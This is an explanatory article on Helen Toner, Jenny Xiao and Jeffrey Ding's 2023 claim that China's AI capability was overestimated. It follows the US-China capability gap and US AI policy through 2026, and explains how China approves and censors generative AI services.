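# Helen Toner and CSET on the overestimation of China's AI capability

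## The race argument and the 2023 reply to it

The race argument is the claim that regulating artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States would let China take the lead. Executives, lobbyists and politicians have used it against privacy and antitrust bills and, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, against rules for AI itself. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding replied in Foreign Affairs in June 2023 that fear of China was a poor reason for Congress not to regulate AI, because Chinese developers trailed American ones by years and already worked under stricter rules.

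Toner has worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, since its founding in 2019. She became its interim executive director in 2025, and ChinaTalk marked the appointment with an interview, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025). She is also a former board member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. When the article came out, Xiao was a partner at the venture capital firm Leonis Capital and Ding taught political science at George Washington University. CSET published the article on its website as an op-ed, and the views in it are those of Toner, Xiao and Ding, not of the centre.

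They wrote mainly about large language models (LLMs), such as the one behind ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. The most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time are called frontier AI. Training them takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, and therefore advanced chips. American companies such as Nvidia design the best of these chips, and US export controls have restricted their sale to China since October 2022. The capability gap is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, measured in time.

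### The argument in its proponents' words

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that one "peril" of regulation was that "you slow down American industry" and China or some other country moves faster. In the same month Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said the United States was in "a relatively precarious position". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had said more bluntly in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." In the same remark, quoted at greater length in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, he proposed waiting "until something bad happens" and working out the rules then. Altman did not go that far. He had called regulation "critical" two months before the hearing, and he worried about rules that slowed the industry too much.

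The race argument predates ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that limits on facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. His notes, which a press photographer captured, included a line on antitrust that read "break up strengthens Chinese companies." The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, finds the same reasoning in a 2021 industry paper against four antitrust bills and in a letter from former defence officials. Politico later found that all twelve of the letter's signatories had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies. Those ties are a reason to examine the argument closely, though it may still be right.

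The stakes of the race argument have grown since. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, gave Congress perhaps the starkest account of them in January 2026. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) called AI "the pivotal technology" and said it will settle whether the United States and its allies or "an axis of totalitarian regimes" can lead in nearly every other technology, civil and military. Anyone who accepts this will find it hard to name a benefit of regulation that would justify losing the lead. Pottinger himself, though, wanted Congress to reverse the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and he made no case against regulating American developers. He also thinks the United States is ahead, and he dismissed talk of an unstoppable China as "defeatism".

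In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration argues that the high stakes of AI call for fewer rules. The introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments from the think tank's researchers, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and compares it to the space race. In the body of the plan, available in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration writes that America's private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if the country is to keep its leadership. The plan directs federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before sending it AI-related money. It leaves states free to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it treats rules as a handicap in a contest with China.

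### The reply, step by step

Toner, Xiao and Ding accept that the worry makes sense in the abstract. It would not serve American interests if rules crippled the domestic industry while unregulated Chinese firms flourished. Their case is that the facts do not fit the worry, and it has this structure:

1. Chinese LLMs lag behind American ones, by at least two or three years in the opinion of Chinese researchers the authors had spoken with.
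2. Chinese labs depend on research published abroad and on American chips.
3. Chinese developers already work under tighter political, regulatory and economic constraints than their American counterparts.
4. Therefore, even if new rules slowed American firms, China "does not appear poised to surge ahead".

The authors say "even if" because they doubt that regulation would slow American firms at all. Navigating AI Risks, which made a parallel argument around the same time, gives an example that supports this doubt. In 1974 Congress limited what credit card holders had to pay for fraudulent charges. Payment networks could no longer pass those losses on, and they developed one of the first commercial uses of neural networks to detect fraud. One success does not show that the benefits of AI rules would outweigh their costs, but a rule can cost firms little or even benefit them.

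"The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" compares Chinese developers, who depend on foreign work, to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream. If the leaders ease off, the follower probably slows too, a conclusion that the lag alone would not support. The point about constraints directly answers Schmidt, who had imagined a rival with no rules to obey. If Chinese firms carry the heavier regulatory burden, a new American rule would reduce an existing US advantage rather than give China one. Whether Chinese rules are the heavier burden and how large the lag is are both empirical questions.

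The authors conclude from this that American lawmakers are acting from "a position of strength" and should pass legislation that makes existing guidance enforceable. They mean the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, neither of which was binding. They leave open where to house new regulatory powers, what role outside auditors should play, what developers should have to disclose and who should be liable when AI does harm. They add that the United States most risks falling behind in regulation, because China was already regulating AI and the European Union was close to passing its AI Act.

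They also cite the Cold War as a warning. American officials overestimated Soviet strength and made policy to close a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed. The comparison shows that governments can overrate a rival for years and base policy on the mistake. It is weaker evidence about AI, because it cannot show that anyone is making the same mistake now. It also fits only part of the race argument. The officials of the 1950s feared that the Soviet Union was ahead, while most people who cite China when arguing against AI rules believe that the United States leads and could lose its place.

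### How much of a lead a rule uses up

For those people, the argument depends on how much regulation hinders innovation and how large the American lead is, two quantities that Navigating AI Risks sets out explicitly. As an invented example, suppose a safety rule causes a one-time delay of three months for every American developer, while Chinese developers continue at the same pace. The rule would cut a 24-month lead to 21 months, but it would halve a six-month lead, and a second such rule would eliminate it.

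Whether the slowdown is permanent also matters. Again for illustration, a rule that made American work a tenth slower for good would set it back six months every five years. At that rate, a 24-month lead would last 20 years and a six-month lead only five.

These sums assume that Chinese developers advance independently, so they change if those developers follow in the American slipstream. If Chinese labs could only reproduce American work after a fixed delay of 24 months, a three-month pause would shrink the lead to 21 months for a while. The Chinese labs would then reach the point where the Americans had paused, find nothing new to copy for three months, and fall back to 24 months behind. Real developers both copy and advance independently, so the permanent loss would be between zero and three months.

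Toner, Xiao and Ding estimated the size of the US lead but not how much regulation would reduce it. With a lead of two or three years, this omission hardly mattered, since few plausible rules would slow developers that much. With a lead of a few months, the same conclusion would hold only for rules that caused little delay. Some of the rules they had in mind probably meet that condition. Navigating AI Risks expects reporting and transparency requirements to have a minimal effect on the pace of research. Requiring developers to obtain a licence before each release could cause a longer delay.

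People also disagree about why the lead matters. If AI has a finish line, beyond which the winner can shut others out, a three-month lead at the right moment could decide the outcome, and no delay is safe. *The Myth of the AI Race*, a later article also in Foreign Affairs, criticizes Washington for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". If the technology spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, a country can lose a few months and make them up later.

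### Does talk of a race produce one?

People who argue about the race often conflate three claims: that China is ahead, that regulation would forfeit an American lead, and that talk of a race itself produces one. Toner, Xiao and Ding dispute the first two but say little about the third. They worry that an inflated view of China will keep Congress from regulating, and they don't discuss how Beijing might respond to American rhetoric. A large Chinese lag removes one justification for that rhetoric, but a country that is well behind can still become alarmed and start racing.

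Two of the three, Toner and Ding, had examined the rhetoric before. In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, they and Zwetsloot noted that Google had fewer than 300 results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that the story of a race carries its own risks, apart from those of any actual race. Werner argued in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) that an us-versus-them framing wins government support at home and gives China a reason to join the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds no obvious public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but warns that China "may feel compelled" to try if the narrative takes hold.

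This reasoning depends on two claims. The first is that China is not already racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes the fullest case for this. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national AI plan, does not mention AGI and focuses on using AI across industries, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba do talk of pursuing AGI, but they have a fraction of the money American labs have. Pottinger's testimony complicates this claim. Xi Jinping called technology "the main battleground" in 2024, and in December 2025 Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry. The two accounts are compatible, because China can compete hard in technology without aiming at AGI, but neither suggests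 that American rhetoric alone would provoke China into a race.

The other requirement is that American talk changes what China does, and here the evidence is thin. Transformer relays an anecdote from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there remarked that its opening line about dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one comment, and the United States had by then spent almost three years restricting China's supply of chips, which gives Beijing a more tangible reason to build its own. Separating the effect of the talk from the effect of the controls would be difficult. CSET has a part in that history too: Transformer, citing WIRED, traces key work on the 2022 controls to officials who had overlapped at the centre and at the White House science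 office. (The funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has backed both CSET and Transformer.)

The case that race talk weakens regulation at home is stronger, because it does not depend on Beijing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms race frame limits what governments attempt domestically and reduces international efforts to "toothless statements of principle". Transformer reports that in 2024 a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told California residents that SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, describing the real race to AGI as mostly among US-based companies. If so, a rule that bound all of them equally would not change their ranking.

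### The race argument in US policy now

By 2026 the president himself was making the race argument. The government's formal arrangements for overseeing AI are mostly voluntary. *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (Wiley, 2026) describes an order of 2 June 2026 that created a framework for federal access to advanced models before release, which developers can decline to join. In the same month the White House banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks over fears about their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to rely on export control law because the country had no safety law specific to AI, as Garekar (2026) points out in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

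The race argument faced its hardest public test that September. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down together under safety standards coordinated by democratic governments, and for negotiations with China. Altman, whose 2023 warning Toner, Xiao and Ding had quoted, agreed with him, but Trump did not. Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but not if they meant losing America's "edge". Both men took an American lead for granted and defended the claim that regulation could forfeit it. That claim depends more on how large the lead is than on whether it exists.

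David Sacks, a White House adviser, made a different objection, which did not depend on China's AI capability. He wrote that companies that found their own models frightening could slow down without anyone's permission, and he suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord asks for four levels of checks on AI companies, among them evaluation by outsiders and independent oversight at board level, and that Trump considered it "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice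 President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord also mentions future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is weighing whether to make the commitments legally binding.

Outside auditors thus have a place in American policy, a role that Toner, Xiao and Ding left open in 2023, but there is still no enforceable law, which was the point of their article. Amodei's other request, for talks with Beijing, has not fared well either. The Star reported that by 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

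## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Toner, Xiao and Ding took much of their evidence about Chinese models from research that two of them had published two months earlier. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) examined 26 models that Chinese labs released between 2020 and 2022. They looked for the most significant language models and multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text), judging by training compute and the number of parameters, the values set in training that determine what a model does. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese labs, some of whom had helped build the models. The 26 included both BaGuaLu, which had 14.5 trillion parameters and ran on a supercomputer, and ConSERT, which its developers trained on a single chip in a few minutes.

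Ding and Xiao compared the best of these models with Western ones by size and by performance on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Size was a rough proxy for performance, because larger models had tended to do better. OpenAI announced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020, and within a year Huawei had a slightly larger model, PanGu-α. On benchmarks, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a test of English comprehension. Many of the 26 models were trained only on Chinese text and tested only in Chinese, which made comparison difficult. Even so, Ding and Xiao concluded that the top Chinese models were "not far behind" the best in the West.

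Most of the models depended on American chips. According to the Foreign Affairs article, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese ones. Ding and Xiao don't identify the chip maker for the other six. They list ERNIE 3.0 Titan among the three that used Chinese chips, although Baidu trained it partly on Nvidia chips. Zidong Taichu, trained on Huawei hardware, would bring the count to three.

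### Why parameter counts misled

In the summer of 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, announced WuDao 2.0, a family of models with a combined 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Forbes called it "bigger, stronger, faster AI from China", but a combined total is a poor measure of how well any one model works. The family included a language model, an image generator and two multimodal models. By the sizes Ding and Xiao list, those four add up to a little over 300 billion parameters, so most of the 1.75 trillion remains unexplained. When they wrote, no paper clearly described a single model with 1.75 trillion parameters. They also doubted that WuDao 2.0's scores on some benchmarks were comparable with GPT-3's, because the two teams may have worded the questions differently.

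A high count can mislead even when there is only one model, because a model also needs enough training. Researchers measure training in petaFLOP/s-days, one of which is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a day. Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α after 796 of these, against 3,650 for GPT-3, or about 22%. (Another figure in Ding and Xiao's table would put it nearer 18%.)

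PanGu-α was even shorter of data. It had about 200 billion parameters but was trained on only 40 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla model led to a rule of thumb that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of compute. By that rule, PanGu-α needed 4 trillion tokens and got 1% of them. This comparison is a little harsh, since the rule wasn't known in 2021 and GPT-3, with 300 billion tokens, reached only about 9% of its own target. But PanGu-α was badly undertrained even by GPT-3's standard. Some Chinese developers were less short of compute. Inspur, a server maker, used 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days to train its Yuan 1.0 model, more than was used for GPT-3.

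### From "not far behind" to years behind

The April study is hard to reconcile with the June article, in which Ding and Xiao wrote with Toner that China trailed by "years, not months", based on what Chinese researchers had said.

GPT-4 probably explains most of the change, because it put Chinese labs that had caught up with GPT-3 a generation behind again. OpenAI released it in March 2023, while the models in the study date from 2022 or earlier and were compared with systems such as GPT-3. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, about 50 times the figure Ding and Xiao give for Yuan 1.0.

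Baidu's launch of Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, also hurt the reputation of Chinese models that spring. The company showed only prerecorded examples, and people who later got access found that the chatbot made mistakes in basic maths and translation. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had earlier topped the SuperGLUE benchmark, so a benchmark record was evidently a poor guide to a product's usefulness.

The estimate of two or three years was also informal. Toner, Xiao and Ding didn't say how many researchers they had asked or what those researchers were comparing, and a lag can be measured in two ways. Someone looking back from the Chinese models of mid-2023 for the last American model of similar quality might well have picked GPT-3, which was three years older. Measuring how long a Chinese lab took to match GPT-4 could have given a much smaller number.

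### The gap since 2023

The gap did turn out to be smaller. DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which works through problems step by step, in January 2025. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters and run them. R1 scores 139 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, compared with 130 for the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 142 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after R1. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) followed with strong open-weight models of their own.

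The US government now measures the gap too, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind the best American ones, and in November of that year CAISI reached the same verdict on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. Its 2026 evaluations, of DeepSeek V4 Pro and of GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), put dates on the lag. Two less formal estimates are worth setting beside them. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the evaluation site Arena, gave one in July 2026, which the Chinese news site Guancha relayed (观察者网, *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了*, 2026). The other comes from the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

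| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models on its index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, from any country | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
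| July 2026 | Stoica, in Guancha | His impression after Kimi K3 came out | 2 to 3 months, down from 6 to 9 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | 93 days |

None of these comes near two or three years, and the widest gap Epoch AI found is 14 months. The article's claim about capability therefore went out of date quickly, if it was ever right on this kind of measure. Its prediction that China would not surge ahead has proved more accurate, since every frontier model on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

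The choice of tests accounts for much of the spread. CAISI uses a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the difference between them determines the model's chance of solving the task. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so their odds differ by a factor of about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

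By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with American models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some of them were not public, which made it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them. On a public maths competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is part of the American government, which has a stake in the comparison, but it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. Its private tests seem the better guide to how a model handles work it hasn't practised.

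Those two tests also show why percentages can mislead, since V4 Pro's shortfall is 3% on the first and 44% on the second. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the Chinese shortfall had dropped from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Such figures depend heavily on how many of the tests every leading model can pass, and they do not convert into a lag in months.

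Even Epoch AI's careful index leaves the size of the gap uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, slightly above GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and below GPT-5.2, which was four months old. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI three days later.

The apparent gap also depends on the timing of releases, and is shortest just after a strong Chinese model appears. The best example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the lead "gone", noting that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in Arena's tests of front-end coding. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) found that Kimi K3 outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot itself,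 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

A week later, British and American government testers found a much larger gap in cybersecurity. In the joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so on 20. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the American results include capabilities that the labs don't let the public use.

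By December the gap had widened again, at least on one ranking. The AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reported that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The firm had added harder tasks in late October, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old tests. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they reward long, independent work over answering questions. Raschka's figure of 93 days for the same model can also be right, because three months of progress adds many points when American labs release new models every few weeks.

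### Would China slow down if others did?

The slipstream claim predicts a small, fairly steady gap, but such a gap is weak evidence for the claim, because labs that worked alone with fewer chips might also stay a few months behind. The claim is about what would happen if American developers slowed down, and a record of both sides moving fast can't settle that.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make this point about proposals to slow the frontier. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that derives from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Much of this second part would stall during an American pause.

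Nobody has measured well how much of China's AI progress is homegrown and how much draws on foreign work, but the homegrown part is clearly larger than it was in 2023. Toner, Xiao and Ding were describing labs that mostly reproduced and adjusted foreign research. Qi credits the later catch-up largely to Chinese work on algorithms, model design and efficiency, done with far less compute than American labs had. He also expects Chinese labs to have to rely more on their own methods, because American companies are trying to stop their models' abilities from spreading. If those companies succeed and the gap keeps growing, that would support the claim that China advances in the slipstream of others. For now the claim seems half right, because China would probably slow if others did, but less than it would have in 2023.

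### How much chips matter

The controls of October 2022 left Chinese labs several ways to get compute. In 2023 they could still legally rent advanced American hardware from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, and Axios describes extensive networks that smuggled in restricted Nvidia chips. Washington moved against rental only recently, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The gap therefore narrowed while Chinese labs could still get around the controls, which is weak evidence of what tighter controls would do. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine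 months as the chip controls combine with a crackdown on distillation.

Chinese labs have also needed less compute than the 2023 article suggested. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch's figure for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 11 times as high. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the index and GPT-5, less than six months older, scores 150. Matching a level of capability takes less compute than reaching it first, because methods improve and the follower knows what works. A chip shortage may therefore do more to keep China from leading than from following closely.

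### Complacency, and what a lead is worth

It is partly fair to call the article complacent. It warned Americans about the danger of overrating a rival but said little about underrating one, and three years later some of them had made that second mistake. According to Axios, American AI leaders and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that China lagged by six to 12 months, until Kimi K3 suggested that the lead could shrink far faster than they expected. Toner, Xiao and Ding did allow that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner", but they based a recommendation about lasting laws on a lead that could change within a year or two.

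One reply is that the United States still has a real advantage in compute, even if that puts its models only months ahead, not years. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks China is about to pull ahead, but a weaker one to someone who fears that a lead of a few months is too small to risk losing through regulation.

Ding has a different answer, which does not depend on the size of the lead. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance between countries through diffusion, their slow spread across an economy, and that inventing them first matters less. In the late nineteenth century Germany excelled in chemistry, but the United States gained more from new ways of making machines, partly because it trained a broad base of mechanical engineers. Ding has also argued that China has a "diffusion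 deficit", meaning that it is better at producing new technology than at getting it into wide use.

If Ding is right, American developers could absorb a delay of a few months from a safety rule. But his argument also gives Washington reason to worry about China's open-weight models. Kimi K3 cost 40% less to use than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios, and companies can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Such models are well suited to spreading through an economy, so China's deficit may be shrinking in technology adoption, where Ding thinks it matters. His history also covers technologies that took decades to spread, and it would be a poor guide if AI began to speed up its own development.

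### Other views at CSET

Some analysts at CSET, Toner's own centre, look beyond language models when they assess China. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), William Hannas and colleagues warn that American companies have invested so heavily in LLMs that they could be unprepared if general AI needs another approach. They write that China invests in LLMs too, but that its state-led programme also supports alternatives, including systems modelled more closely on the brain. On this view, the table above could give the lag in months accurately and still leave out the competition that matters. LLMs have kept improving since then, which weakens the case for expecting them to stall but doesn't rule out a better route.

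Military AI is a separate question, because an army has to fit a model into weapons, networks and chains of command. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick, also at CSET, read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found Chinese defence experts worried about their own side's technology, including its data and networks. His findings were similar in outlook to the Foreign Affairs article. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Bresnick and two CSET colleagues examined thousands of the Chinese military's procurement notices and found that it was seeking AI for a wide range of tasks. The findings are compatible, because procurement notices show what an army wants to buy but are poor evidence of whether the technology works.

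## Whether Chinese regulation slows Chinese developers

Toner, Xiao and Ding also claimed that Chinese AI developers work under heavier rules than American ones. This was true of public chatbots in 2023 and still is, because a Chinese company needs government approval before launching one and an American company does not. But most of the Chinese rules govern what a public service may tell its users, so they do not necessarily hold back the underlying models.

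### Getting a chatbot approved

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. With six other agencies it issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which AGORA carries in English and which took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that wants to launch a chatbot on its own model has to take roughly these steps:

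1. Filter the training data and test the model's answers. The method comes from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration. It is formally only a recommendation.
2. File the algorithm with the central CAC. This duty began with 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), also in AGORA, extended it to AI-generated text, images and sound from January 2023.
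3. File the model with the CAC's provincial office, under Article 17 of the Interim Measures. The company submits a security self-assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, among other documents.
4. Give the provincial office test accounts, so that officials can question the model themselves. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
5. Label AI-generated content and display the filing number. The deep synthesis provisions and the Interim Measures both require labels, and in March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued separate rules on them, the *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

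Article 17 applies only to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any chatbot open to the public. A business that builds on a model already on file has the easier task of registering with its local CAC office.

Much of what outsiders know about the third and fourth steps comes from *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk. Bit Wise spoke in 2024 to Chinese lawyers who guide companies through the process. According to the article, filing the algorithm was largely a formality, but the provincial filing was much harder and its procedures kept changing. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners still describe a "dual filing" requirement (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*).

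Scholars disagree about whether registration amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many firms now merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks officials turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan seems closer to the truth for public chatbots, since a company that fails can try again but cannot launch until it passes.

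### The rules as they stood in June 2023

Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote before most of this system existed. They could draw on the deep synthesis provisions, which require a provider to "dispel rumors" when it finds that someone has used its service to spread false information. They took this to mean that companies would be held responsible for any output that contradicted the Communist Party line. The provision mentions only false information, but in China the authorities have a large say in what counts as false.

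The article also argued that developers had only crude ways to control what an LLM wrote, so a company afraid of punishment under censorship rules had to block many harmless questions along with the sensitive ones. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that Chinese models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

The third piece of evidence was the April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures. Toner helped translate it (Huang, Toner and colleagues, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, 2023) and commented on it that month for DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum run from Stanford. The draft would have made providers guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. She thought this requirement might push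 Chinese teams to build better filters, but that they would more likely struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep up.

The draft was already out of date when the article appeared. The CAC had approved a softer text internally on 23 May, according to Sun and Zeng in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, but did not publish it until 10 July.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Interim Measures |
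|---|---|---|
| Research | Covers "research, development, and use" | Exempt if the developer offers no service to the mainland public |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve them |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
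| Forbidden output | Filter it and retrain within three months to stop it recurring | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that can shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension |
| Access through an API (a connection for other companies' software) | Provider answers for the content | Provider still answers for the content |

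The changes to research and training data mattered most. In April Toner had noticed that the draft's stated scope included research, although its later articles applied only to providers. The final text exempted researchers, but a company that launches a public service must also follow the rules on training data. Losing the fines mattered less because the maximum was under $15,000 and the authorities kept the power to suspend a service.

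Sun and Zeng read the final text as stricter than the draft in one respect, because it lets inspectors demand the training data and algorithms themselves rather than only descriptions of them. Overall, though, developers benefited from the consultation. Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to feedback from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime, and from legal experts.

### What censorship costs a model

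In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies explained why chatbots were a new problem for Chinese censors. Searching for forbidden words would not work on a system that writes new text, so developers would have to train the model to be politically reliable. If they overdid it, the answers would become predictable and dull.

The national standard limits both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation of the final text, lists 31 risks and requires at least 2,000 test questions to cover them. When testers put 1,000 or more of these questions to the model, at least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. The developer also keeps 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must answer, some of them about China's political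 system and history. Testers draw at least 300 from each set. If they draw exactly 300 from each, the model passes if it refuses at least 285 of the first set and no more than 15 of the second.

These thresholds are fairly lenient, since a model could give 100 forbidden answers in 1,000 and still pass. But officials often want more than the minimum. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and aim for a refusal rate of at least 97%, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide to the 2024 draft.

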